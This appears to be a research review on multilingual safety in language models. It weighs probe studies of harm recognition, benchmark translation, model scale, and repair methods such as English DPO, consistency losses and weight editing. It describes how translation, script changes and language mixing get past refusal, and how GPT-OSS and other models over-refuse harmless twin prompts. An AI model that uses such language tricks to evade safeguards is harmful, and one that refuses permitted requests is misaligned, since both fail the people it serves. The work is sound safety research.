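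Even the two halves of XSTest are easy to separate in English, where Balani and Panda's probes reach 0.997 and 0.998. Schwarz built a harder test from 70 pairs of harmless and harmful requests, each pair on the same topic and similarly phrased, such as analysing a malicious program in an authorised investigation and adapting it for unauthorised use. On these pairs the AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 for the activation probes, and to about 0.55 for the text-only classifiers. At the threshold set on the easier data, the probe for Llama flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests. So a probe can perform poorly in English too when harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones.

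The models had the information needed to separate these pairs, despite the poor results. When Schwarz trained probes on the matched pairs, they separated held-out pairs with an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 in the three models tested. A transferred probe can therefore score low even when the model encodes the difference. Balani and Panda never trained a probe on Amharic, so their 0.561 could mean that Qwen barely encodes the difference in Amharic or that it encodes it in another direction.

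The choice of layer makes the second possibility more likely. Each layer was chosen for its probe accuracy in English, which gave layer 13 of 28 in Qwen for easy negatives and layer 23 for hard ones. Languages tend to share representations most in the middle layers, as Kompella and Mahajan found in Sarvam-30B, so an English probe might transfer badly at layer 23 only because the activations are becoming more specific to each language. Reporting both conditions at both layers would be an easy way to check this.

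Balani and Panda read the last template token, so their probe is open to the same objection as Aziz and colleagues' score. It could have learned readiness to refuse, because a well-trained model refuses XSTest's unsafe questions in English and answers most of the safe ones. By the earlier calculation, a score that recorded only Qwen's final decision would have an AUROC of about 0.50 in Amharic and 0.57 in Swahili. The probe's AUROC for Qwen in Swahili is much higher, at 0.786, so it must detect more than the final decision there. In Amharic, its AUROC is 0.561, close to what a probe of refusal alone would give. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ.

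Measuring at other token positions could change the result considerably. In four instruction-tuned models given English prompts, Llorente-Saguer found that a harm direction taken across all the tokens of a prompt was about 73 degrees from one taken at the last template token, though both separated harmful from harmless prompts well. Balani and Panda themselves cite Doda's finding that probes on the final token miss evidence of harm at earlier positions.

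### Whether XSTest survives translation

Balani and Panda translated XSTest with a small version of NLLB-200, an open translation model from Meta. Many of XSTest's safe questions are safe because of a detail that a translation could easily lose. The table groups the ten prompt types, each with 25 safe questions.

| Prompt types | Safe questions | Why the question is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Homonyms, figurative language | 50 | An alarming word has a second, harmless meaning, as in "killing time" |
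| Safe targets, safe contexts | 50 | The target or setting is harmless, such as weeds in a garden or a video game |
| Definitions, historical events | 50 | The question asks only for a meaning or a fact |
| Two kinds of nonsensical discrimination | 50 | Either the group or the discrimination makes no sense |
| Privacy of public or fictional figures | 50 | The information is public or the person doesn't exist |

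Double meanings are the clearest problem. If the software translates "killing time" word for word, the result may be nonsense in Telugu or sound violent. Translating it back word for word restores the English phrase, so chrF stays high. If the software instead finds a natural Telugu idiom with no violent word, the prompt becomes an easy negative, and chrF might be lower even though the translation is better.

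It is possible to work out how much damage this would need to do. Suppose that a share $p$ of the harmless prompts lose their harmless meaning and score like the harmful ones, while the rest still give an AUROC of 0.99. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.99\,(1 - p) + 0.5\,p.$$

If translation ruined all the homonyms and figures of speech, $p$ would be 0.2 and the AUROC would be 0.89. If it also ruined the safe targets and contexts, $p$ would be 0.4 and the AUROC would fall to 0.79, the value Balani and Panda found in Swahili and Telugu. For the AUROC to fall to Amharic's 0.561, $p$ would have to be 0.88. Lost meanings could therefore explain much of the fall in Swahili and Telugu, but only if the translations were much worse than their chrF scores suggest. A review by native speakers would show whether they were.

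The paper also misdescribes its harmful prompts. It calls the 200 contrast prompts "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones", but they are the unsafe prompts in Röttger and colleagues' test set. If the description were correct, the hard condition would compare two sets of safe prompts and could not test harm recognition. Probably only the description is wrong, since the paper labels these prompts as harmful and its counts of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts match the original test set.

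Balani and Panda ran no interventions, and Oppong and colleagues describe their own evidence as correlational. Balani and Panda propose adding an English harmfulness direction to see whether the separation between harmful and harmless prompts returns, and suggest that a failure in Amharic would point to a deeper deficit. But adding the same vector to every activation moves harmful and harmless prompts equally, so it can't improve separation at the layer where it is added. Any improvement would have to come from how later layers process the change.

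### Distance from harmless prompts

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (ICML 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how far harmful prompts lie from the region of activation space that harmless prompts occupy. This distance is much smaller in low-resource languages than in English. The paper calls the difference in distance between English and another language the spatial margin gap, and reports that this gap correlates strongly with the rate at which harmful requests succeed.

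This counts against a pure action failure, in which harmful requests in low-resource languages would stand out as clearly as they do in English. It doesn't distinguish a recognition failure from a score shift, because distance falls in both. Scarce training data could also explain the correlation by reducing the margin and the refusal rate separately.

The paper then trains models with a method called SMO, which uses the gap on each training example as a signal of how much the other language has to improve. SMO is designed to leave performance in English unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the success rate of harmful requests in low-resource languages to near zero, often exactly zero, while general multilingual performance stayed strong.

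This result is useful in practice, but it supports the diagnosis less strongly. Training can change every step from reading a request to answering it, so the method could have improved recognition, strengthened the link from recognition to refusal, or both. It could also have made the models more cautious in general, which might not show up in scores for general ability.

### Harmless twins in 18 languages

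Ifebi and colleagues built a test set, Minionese, that pairs each harmful request with a harmless version. They took 385 requests from AdvBench and used GPT-5.4 to replace the harmful phrases with benign ones, for example changing a request for a letter inciting violence to one for a letter encouraging peace. Reviewers checked that sentence structure and length stayed the same. The researchers then used Google Translate to translate the requests into 17 other languages and sorted the 18 languages into four tiers. Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili are in the third tier, and Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese are in the fourth.

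Ifebi and colleagues argue that the matching stops a probe from relying on surface features. The matching removes differences in length and structure, but "violence" and "peace" are still different words. Word-only classifiers can do very well on this kind of data, and one that Schwarz trained on his matched pairs reached an AUROC of 0.955 on held-out pairs. Good separation in Minionese is therefore limited evidence that a model recognises harm, but poor separation is stronger evidence that it doesn't, since the probe did poorly even though the words differed.

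The researchers trained a separate probe for each language in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. This avoids the main weakness of Balani and Panda's probes, which might fail in another language only because the model encodes harm differently there. From the early layers onward, the AUROC was at least 0.85 in the first three tiers, which include Swahili. It fell mainly in the fourth tier, and in Yoruba and Zulu it approached chance in the late layers of all three models. Guaraní had the worst silhouette scores, which were near zero or negative throughout.

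The Yoruba result and the separation that Aziz and colleagues found could both be correct, although they seem to conflict. Aziz and colleagues took their scores at layers 10, 15 and 20, not at the end of the network. The two results would be consistent if the models encode some information about harm in the middle layers but fail to carry it to the end, at least at the template token that both studies appear to have used.

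Ifebi and colleagues classify failures as upstream when the harm signal is too weak to trigger refusal, downstream when the model represents harm but suppresses the refusal signal, and mixed when both signals are weak. Most failures were mixed, a few in the fourth tier were upstream, and none were purely downstream. They conclude that harmful requests in low-resource languages succeed because the refusal direction receives too little input.

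The absence of downstream failures is less informative than it sounds, because the classification relies on an assumed threshold. The researchers treat an activation as triggering refusal when its projection onto the refusal direction exceeds 0.95, at every layer and in every model. But the gap between harmful and harmless English prompts along the main refusal direction is 9.7 in Qwen and 2.8 in Llama, so the threshold is about a tenth of the gap in Qwen and a third of it in Llama. It would be better to measure the level at which each model starts to refuse and use that as its threshold.

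Another of their results fits the starvation account poorly. If refusal is weak because it receives too little harm signal, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. Across languages, the correlation between the two is 0.53 in Qwen, as expected, but −0.79 in Aya and −0.68 in Llama. It is hard to see how starvation could produce the negative correlations, and Ifebi and colleagues call for more research on them.

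They also tested how many refusal directions transfer from English. They fitted cones of up to five perpendicular directions, rewarding those that separated harmful from harmless prompts both in English and in the other languages. Only the first direction transferred. Its average margin in the other languages was 5.3 in Qwen, 3.8 in Aya and 0.75 in Llama, but it was near zero in the fourth tier. The other four directions had margins near zero or below.

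Part of this follows from geometry. If the margin is the difference $m$ between the harmful and harmless means, measured along each direction, then for any perpendicular directions $b_0, \dots, b_4$ of length 1,

$$\sum_{i=0}^{4} (b_i \cdot m)^2 \le |m|^2.$$

Once $b_0$ points nearly along $m$, the other directions can capture little of the separation. But a direction with a margin of zero could still cause refusal when added. The researchers never added or removed these directions, so their result shows that one direction captures most of the shared separation, but not that refusal outside English depends on only one direction.

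### Other scripts and mixed languages

Minionese also includes prompts in an unusual script and prompts that mix English with another language. Ifebi and colleagues found that changing the script weakened refusal most in well-resourced languages that don't normally use the Latin alphabet, and had little effect in many languages that do. Mixing languages weakened refusal somewhat in every tier, and the tiers differed much less than they did with full translation.

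A model learns a language mostly in its usual script, and the same words in another script become different and often shorter tokens. The model may then handle a language with plenty of training data as if it had very little. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the harm representation collapses in these prompts, which would be a recognition failure.

A mixed prompt contains a lot of English, so the model's overall grasp of the request depends less on the other language. This would explain the small difference between tiers. But the model can follow the English and still misread the part that makes the request harmful. Ifebi and colleagues suggest instead that mixing disrupts the model's identification of the language. They didn't test this, but they propose checking it by copying activations between prompts.

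Some of the figures on script are hard to accept. The paper reports that Qwen's non-refusal rate in Yoruba is 75% with ordinary translation but 0% after conversion to Latin script. Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so the conversion should change little. The paper also puts that 0% at 38 points below the English baseline, and Russian at 48 points below it. If the baseline is the same for both, it is 38%, and the Russian rate would be negative. The general pattern may still hold, but the individual numbers need checking.

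All the behavioural results count any non-refusal as a successful attack. The researchers first excluded incoherent answers, but their filter passed nearly everything because it checks only length, valid characters and whether software can identify the language as English or the target language. In 2023, about two thirds of GPT-4's answers to harmful Guaraní requests were too unclear to classify, and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters seem unlikely to do much better. The reported rates for the fourth tier therefore probably include many useless answers.

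### How much language coverage explains

Kompella and Mahajan also matched harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, but found a strong harm signal in Sarvam-30B for Indian languages. So the choice of harmless prompts can't be the only reason studies disagree. The model's language coverage probably matters too, since Llama and Qwen were likely trained on very little Yoruba or Zulu.

Aya-Expanse fits this explanation well. Cohere built it for 23 languages, including all six of the high- and mid-resource languages in Balani and Panda's study but not Telugu, Swahili or Amharic. With hard negatives, its AUROC is at least 0.965 in the six languages it covers and at most 0.804 in the other three. Its AUROC for Hindi also falls less than Qwen's, by 0.019 compared with 0.069. The amount of text in a language that a model learned from may predict recognition better than the amount on the web.

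Coverage could also account for some of the variation that Aziz and colleagues found between models. In Amharic, Qwen refused harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same low rate, as a model with an AUROC near 0.56 might. Gemma refused far more of the harmful ones. The gate still flagged most of the harmful requests in Qwen, but it may have responded largely to vocabulary. If coverage is the explanation, Gemma's AUROC in Amharic should stay well above Qwen's on hard negatives. Neither Balani and Panda nor Ifebi and colleagues included Gemma.

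Developers rarely publish how much text they used in each language, so the explanation can easily become circular, with researchers inferring good coverage from good recognition and then using the coverage to explain the recognition. An independent measure of understanding would avoid this. For example, the summary task that Nawal and colleagues used could show whether separation on hard negatives improves as understanding does.

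Understanding a harmful request doesn't guarantee refusal, however. The closed models that Nawal and colleagues tested understood nearly all the harmful Lao requests and labelled most as harmful when asked, yet they complied with far more harmful requests in Lao than in English. Poor coverage is a good explanation for Qwen's results in Amharic, but not for the closed models' results in Lao.

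## Whether larger models share more between languages and refuse more evenly

Most of the experiments on activations used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the models most people use. As models grow, they could change in how much they share between languages, how well they separate harmful requests from harmless ones in each language, and how evenly they refuse. These could change independently. A model could share more between English and Chinese without learning any more Yoruba, and better safety training could make refusal more even across languages without changing how the model represents harm.

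### Sharing between languages

In 2025 Anthropic reported that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The researchers took paragraphs on many topics in English, French and Chinese and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of active features for a paragraph and its translation, their overlap is

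$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Some features are active in almost any text, so the researchers compared the overlap between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. The overlap between translations was highest in the middle layers. Haiku shared more features across languages than the smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

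This comparison covers only two models and three high-resource languages. It doesn't show how much Haiku shares between English and Yoruba, or whether the shared features include those for harm.

*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) reports a similar trend in models' answers. Larger models in the Gemma and Qwen families gave more consistent answers to the same questions across languages. Agreement was higher in science and mathematics than in other subjects. The researchers expected less agreement on ethics because cultural norms influence ethical judgments, and judgments about harm are probably closer to ethics than to mathematics.

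Other evidence only partly supports the idea that larger models share more between languages. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared the parts of a model that make verbs agree with their subjects, in models including Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Qwen2 with 0.5 to 7 billion. Similarity between languages rose with size in some model families but levelled off or barely changed in others.

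### Separating harmful from harmless requests

There is much less evidence about harm itself. Wang and colleagues got similar ablation results in models of several sizes, including Qwen2.5-14B, so the shared final step towards refusal is not limited to one model size. But they published silhouette scores only for their three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Ivanova's results for Qwen2.5-14B allow a rough comparison with theirs for Qwen2.5-7B, because both studies used the PolyRefuse prompts and the same classifier.

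| Model | Complied, English | Complied, Yoruba | Silhouette, English | Silhouette, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 74.0% | 0.389 | 0.288 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.9% | 61.5% | 0.356 | 0.085 |

The larger model refused more in both languages, but its silhouette scores were lower in both, and far lower in Yoruba. These scores are weak evidence that separation got worse, because they come from different layers and compact clusters probably inflate the smaller model's score in Yoruba. A proper test would apply the same probe, with hard negatives, to several sizes of one model family.

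### Refusal in Llama and Apertus

Direct comparisons of refusal between model sizes have given conflicting results. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. They class Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource, a loose use of the term, especially for Polish. The table shows the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer. The last two columns are for versions whose refusal direction other developers had removed. Krasnodębska and colleagues then retrained these versions to refuse, using only English examples.

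| Language | 8B | 70B | 8B, retrained in English | 70B, retrained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Polish | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Slovak | 12.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 13.5 |
| Lithuanian | 15.4 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 8.2 |
| Slovenian | 33.7 | 7.4 | 2.1 | 19.8 |
| Latvian | 34.6 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 7.5 |
| Average, six high-resource | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Average, six low-resource | 18.5 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 9.1 |

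In the original models, the gap between the two groups of languages shrinks from 16.5 points to 2.8. The test may slightly favour the 70B model, because the researchers kept a request only if safety classifiers accepted a refusal this model wrote for it. That is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one in Latvian. But the researchers didn't measure refusal of harmless requests, so the larger model could simply be more cautious in these languages.

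After retraining in English, the larger model refuses less evenly across languages than the smaller one. A possible reason is that the 70B model kept answering in the language of the request, while the 8B model's share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If the 8B model switched to English when it refused, it may have used its English training more directly. Krasnodębska and colleagues also note that forcing small models to answer in the user's language can make them less safe.

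In Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, a larger model did not refuse more evenly across languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built harmful requests in up to 60 languages from two English sets, HarmBench and WildGuardMix. They replaced the harmful phrases with labelled slots, translated the rest, and filled the slots again. They also filled the slots with innocent phrases to make matching harmless requests. All figures in the table are percentages.

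| Model | HarmBench, English: harmful answers | HarmBench, translated: harmful answers | HarmBench twins refused | WildGuardMix, English: harmful answers | WildGuardMix, translated: harmful answers | WildGuardMix twins refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 7.5 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 25.1 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 29.6 |
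| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 17.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 45.1 |

Apertus 70B gave more harmful answers to translated requests than the 8B model did, and it refused fewer of their harmless counterparts. It seems to refuse less overall outside English, rather than being worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The newer 8B model gave far fewer harmful answers than either, but it refused a quarter or more of the harmless requests.

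These refusals of harmless twins are probably overstated, because human reviewers agreed that a twin was harmless only 65% of the time. The English columns are also an imperfect baseline, because they use the original requests, while the translated requests have new phrases in the slots. This difference may partly explain why Llama 3.3 looks safer in translation than in English.

Refusal rates can vary more between model families than between model sizes. Aziz and colleagues tested three models of similar size, but Gemma refused more than twice as many harmful requests in low-resource languages as Qwen or Llama did.

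### What changes along with size

Larger and newer models often have more multilingual training text, a different tokeniser and different safety training. Any of these could make refusal more consistent across languages, even if the number of parameters had no effect. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B share a tokeniser and much of their training data, so comparing them is a better test of the effect of size than comparing two models from different years.

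The amount and mix of training text affect how much models share between languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that were each trained on a single language. Their representations of the same sentences became more alike as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), changing the proportion of English in the training text affected the shared representations, but they formed even when no language dominated. Some sharing also occurs in small models. In *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026), representations that reflect how closely languages are related appeared early in the training of models with only 160 and 410 million parameters.

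More parameters don't necessarily bring understanding of a language with little text. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, gives these accuracies for five sizes of Gemma 3:

| Language | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 24.5% | 30.0% | 50.6% | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| Amharic | 24.0% | 27.8% | 30.3% | 39.2% | 41.3% |

The smallest model is at chance in both languages. The paper calls the improvement in Amharic negligible, which seems to slightly understate Gemma's improvement but fits Qwen 3, whose accuracy was 29.6% with 1.7 billion parameters and 30.7% with 32 billion.

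The gap in ability between languages can even widen with model size. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models on tasks for AI agents in 11 languages. Scores in English were higher than the average for the other ten by 8.1 points in a model with 35 billion parameters and by 12.7 points in one with 397 billion. The larger model also did better than the smaller one in the other languages. These results are a reason not to assume that every multilingual gap closes with scale, although the tests did not measure safety.

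None of these studies measures sharing, separation and refusal in the same family of models, so we can't tell whether greater sharing improves recognition of harm, or whether better recognition is why Llama 70B refuses more evenly.

### How better understanding could increase harm

A model has to understand a harmful request to answer it usefully, so as it learns a language, it could give more harmful answers before it gives fewer. GPT-4's results from 2023 are suggestive, since it engaged with fewer harmful requests in Hmong than in Zulu but did not refuse more in Hmong.

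A simple invented model shows when this would happen. Let $u$ be the share of harmful requests in a language that the model understands well enough to answer. Suppose that recognising harm takes a finer grasp of the language than answering does, so that the model refuses only a share $0.98u$ of the requests it understands. The share of all harmful requests that get a harmful answer is then

$$h = u\,(1 - 0.98u).$$

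| Requests understood, $u$ | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, $h$ | 9% | 21% | 26% | 22% | 11% | 2% |

If the model understands every English request, its rate of harmful answers in English is 2%. The gap between the other language and English then grows to about 24 points before it closes. This rise depends on refusal lagging behind the ability to answer. If the model refused 98% of the requests it understood, the rate of harmful answers would never exceed 2%.

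This is a hypothesis, and testing it would require following one family of models from poor to good understanding of a language while measuring both harmful answers and refusals. The nearest evidence comes from Nawal and colleagues, who tested models that can fetch a web page of harmful instructions. The share of all requests that ended in a harmful answer is approximately the share for which a model fetched the page multiplied by the share of its later answers that were harmful. The last column averages this estimate over Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

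| Model | English | Lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 55% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 31% | 49% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 11% | 21% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 26% | 28% |
| Four closed models, average | 18% | 43% |

The open models roughly fit the hypothesis. The 3B models did slightly less harm in the lower-resource languages than in English, the 8B and 14B models did much more, and this gap was smaller in the two largest models. The closed models fit less well because, as a group, they understood the most requests but still had a gap about as large as Llama 8B's.

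The two Qwen-2.5 models are the cleanest comparison. The larger one did much less harm than the smaller one in English, but almost as much in the lower-resource languages. In those languages, the larger model was more cautious, fetching the page for 77% of requests, compared with 95% for the smaller model. But it was also more capable, and 65% of its answers after fetching were harmful, compared with 53%, so the two differences nearly cancelled out.

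The setting probably understates how much harm rises with model size, because a small model that couldn't follow an Igbo request could still copy from the English page. In ordinary chat it would have nothing to copy, so harm from the smallest models should be lower and the rise with size steeper.

### Reasoning in English

Some reasoning models write their reasoning mostly in English, whatever the language of the request. Translating a harmful Tamil request into English could help such a model recognise the harm, since its safety training is likely to be strongest in English. This should help only if the translation is accurate.

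GPT-OSS-20B refuses harmful requests very evenly across languages. It gave harmful answers less than 2% of the time in Krasnodębska and colleagues' tests, where it almost always replied with the same one-sentence refusal in English. With Neuwinger and colleagues' translated requests, it did so at most 0.5% of the time. But it also refused 32% to 45% of the harmless twins, so this evenness comes partly from refusing too much. Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers just as rarely but refused far fewer twins.

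Reasoning in English doesn't guarantee refusal. Sarvam-30B apparently reasoned mostly in English but still answered some harmful requests in Indian languages. Comparing it with GPT-OSS can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in their data and safety training.

A better experiment would vary the depth of reasoning within one model. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) does this with Gemini 3 Flash, at three depths, to study how well abilities transfer between languages. The same comparison with harmful and harmless requests would show whether longer reasoning makes refusal more even across languages or only more frequent. Also controlling the language of the reasoning would show whether any improvement comes from reasoning in English.

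## What repairs show about the cause

Researchers have restored refusal in low-resource languages by training models further, editing a few of their weights or adding classifiers. Each repair is also a rough test of the three explanations, and it is more informative when it adds less in the language concerned. If training in English alone restores refusal in Latvian, the model probably already recognised much of the harm in Latvian, because English examples can't teach it Latvian. Training that includes harmful Latvian requests is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned to recognise them during the repair.

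### Training on English alone

Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained models that had lost their refusal direction, so they could attribute any later refusals to the new training. After retraining on only English examples, their 8B Llama gave far fewer harmful answers in Latvian than the original model. This suggests that harm recognition in Latvian was largely intact, unless the retrained model had simply become more cautious.

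*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that English training helped languages with little data much less. The study used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The table shows the percentage of answers judged safe on a held-out set of safety prompts. The paper classes every language in the table except English as low-resource. The "consistency" columns show results with a second training objective added, which is explained below.

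| Language | Qwen2.5-7B: original | English DPO | DPO + consistency | Gemma-2-9B: original | English DPO | DPO + consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| Bengali | 53.3 | 70.6 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 95.6 |
| Urdu | 33.9 | 50.6 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 92.5 | 97.2 |
| Pashto | 21.1 | 30.0 | 91.1 | 41.1 | 48.7 | 95.0 |
| Kurdish | 12.2 | 17.2 | 97.2 | 18.9 | 16.6 | 95.0 |
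| Swahili | 6.1 | 7.2 | 92.8 | 94.4 | 90.9 | 95.6 |

Qwen gains less in languages where its starting rate is lower. A score shift seems to explain only part of this pattern, since a slightly lower threshold helps little where most scores are far below it. If scores follow a normal distribution, the rise in Bengali from 53.3% to 70.6% corresponds to lowering the threshold by 0.46 standard deviations. The same change would have raised Swahili from 6.1% to about 14%, but it rose only to 7.2%. So the English training seems to have shifted scores less in Swahili than in Bengali.

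### Making translations look alike inside the model

The consistency objective trains the model to give a prompt and its translations similar activations. Bu and colleagues take the activation at the last token of each version, pass it through a learned linear map and scale the result to length 1. They then stack the vectors into a matrix and compute its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how the vectors spread over different directions. For each prompt, the loss is

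$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\sigma_1/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\sigma_j/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss favours a single dominant direction. If the vectors for ten languages all point the same way, $\sigma_1$ is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, and the rest are zero. If they are all at right angles, every singular value is 1. The method needs translated prompts but no translated answers.

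With this addition, Qwen's share of safe answers in Swahili rose from 7% to 93%, although the preference data were still in English. Qwen may have initially failed in Swahili because it represented Swahili requests too differently from English ones, but this result doesn't establish that. The loss only compares translations of the same prompt, so it would be just as low if the representations of all prompts, harmful or harmless, pointed in the same direction. A model trained this way on prompts that mostly call for refusal might learn to treat any Swahili prompt as one to refuse.

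The results for small models make this a real concern. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 16% to 93% safe answers in Pashto and from 24% to 89% in Kurdish. The small open models that Nawal and colleagues tested were all larger, yet they understood few of the harmful requests in Igbo. If Qwen2.5-1.5B's understanding of Pashto is similarly weak, it seems unlikely that it could pick out the harmful requests so reliably.

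A simple control would pair each English prompt with the Swahili translation of a different prompt. If refusal rose just as much, shared meaning would not explain the repair.

Bu and colleagues also applied the loss at different layers. Safety improved most when they applied it near the output, while multilingual ability was better when they applied it in the middle-to-late layers. A loss at the final layer also trains all the layers before it, so the safety result doesn't show that the original fault was late in the network. The effect on general ability varied by model. Average accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU fell from 55.2% to 52.7% in Qwen and rose from 49.3% to 54.6% in Gemma.

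The repair also reached languages outside the training set. On MultiJail, Qwen's rate of harmful answers in Javanese fell from 10.2% to 4.1% with English DPO and to 0.3% with the consistency loss. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), whose method also needs no new answer data, trained on four of its ten test languages and reports gains in low-resource languages outside those four. This transfer fits a shared mechanism, but we would also expect it if the model had become more cautious in every language.

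### Copying the English preference for safe answers

A different method trains directly on how strongly the model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measure this preference with a reward gap. For a request $x$ with a safe answer $y_s$ and an unsafe answer $y_u$, the gap is

$$\text{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_s|}\log \pi(y_s \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_u|}\log \pi(y_u \mid x),$$

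where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an answer and $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. Dividing by length matters because refusals tend to be shorter than harmful answers. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\beta\,\text{RG}_{\ell} - \text{RG}_{en}^{\text{orig}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h_{en} - h_{en}^{\text{orig}} \rVert^2\big].$$

The first term pulls the gap in language $\ell$ towards the original model's gap for the same request in English, with $\beta$ as a scaling constant. The second term keeps the activation $h_{en}$ at the last token of the English text close to its original value, to protect the model's abilities in English.

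The method needs only 100 English preference pairs and their machine translations into six languages. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The compliance rates are for MultiJail and count every answer except a meaningful refusal as compliance.

| Language | Reward gap before training | Complied before | Complied after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 14.6% | 2.2% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 16.8% | 1.9% |
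| Chinese | 0.36 | 20.3% | 1.0% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 52.4% | 4.8% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 37.8% | 10.8% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 49.5% | 12.4% |

A gap of 1.58 means that, per token, the model gave the safe answers about 4.9 times the probability of the unsafe ones. In Swahili and Bengali, it gave the two nearly equal probability. Any of the three failures could cause such a small gap, because the gap measures only which answers the model favours, not how it judged the request.

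The target matters. When Zhao, Hu and colleagues replaced the English gap with the Bengali one, average compliance rose from 32% to 58%. Using the average English gap for every request also worked less well than using each request's own gap, so the English gap carries useful information about individual requests. But this doesn't show whether the model already had that information in Bengali or learned it from the training.

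Compliance in English also fell, from 14.6% to 2.2%, and compliance in Bengali ended below where English had started. If the training had only brought the other languages up to the English standard, compliance in English should have stayed roughly the same. The model therefore seems to have become more cautious in general, in addition to any improvement specific to Bengali.

The model did not start refusing everything, since its average score on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation, rose slightly in the six languages, from 4.81 to 4.92 out of 10. But MT-Bench isn't designed to include harmless requests that sound harmful, which an over-cautious model would be most likely to refuse. If the new refusals are selective, the model must have understood many of the requests beforehand, because a hundred examples are too few to teach it much Bengali.

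### Editing a few weights

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) change only weights that feed "safety neurons", units whose activity differs strongly between harmful and harmless prompts. They first multiplied the activity of the English safety neurons by a constant, with no other change. Harmful answers became less common in several languages, but by widely varying amounts. Low-resource languages shared fewer safety neurons with English than high-resource languages did, which Liang and colleagues offer as the reason for the variation.

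The repair makes a small change to the weights, found in a single calculation without further training. The change moves the neurons' response to harmful prompts in other languages towards their response in English, while altering their response to harmless prompts as little as possible. The calculation needs a small set of translated harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows the share of 313 harmful requests that received an answer that Qwen3Guard judged unsafe, before and after the repair.

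| Model | English | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.9% → 0% | 57.2% → 46.0% | 34.8% → 36.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.9% → 1.3% | 35.1% → 20.8% | 12.5% → 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.5% → 4.5% | 50.2% → 35.8% | 31.9% → 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1% → 1.0% | 31.3% → 19.2% | 15.3% → 7.7% |

English is again a useful control because the edit moves other languages towards the English pattern, so there is no obvious reason for English itself to improve. Yet in the two Qwen models, unsafe answers fell by about 80% in English and by only 29% to 39% in Bengali. That looks more like a general push towards refusal than a correction of something specific to Bengali. Hebrew didn't improve in either Llama model, though, so the push isn't universal.

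The edit works about as well with a rank of 4 as with a rank of 512, so it needs to change the weights in only a few independent directions. Liang and colleagues take this as support for a compact shared safety mechanism. But an edit that made the model more likely to refuse in general would also need few directions, since adding a single direction is enough to make a model refuse.

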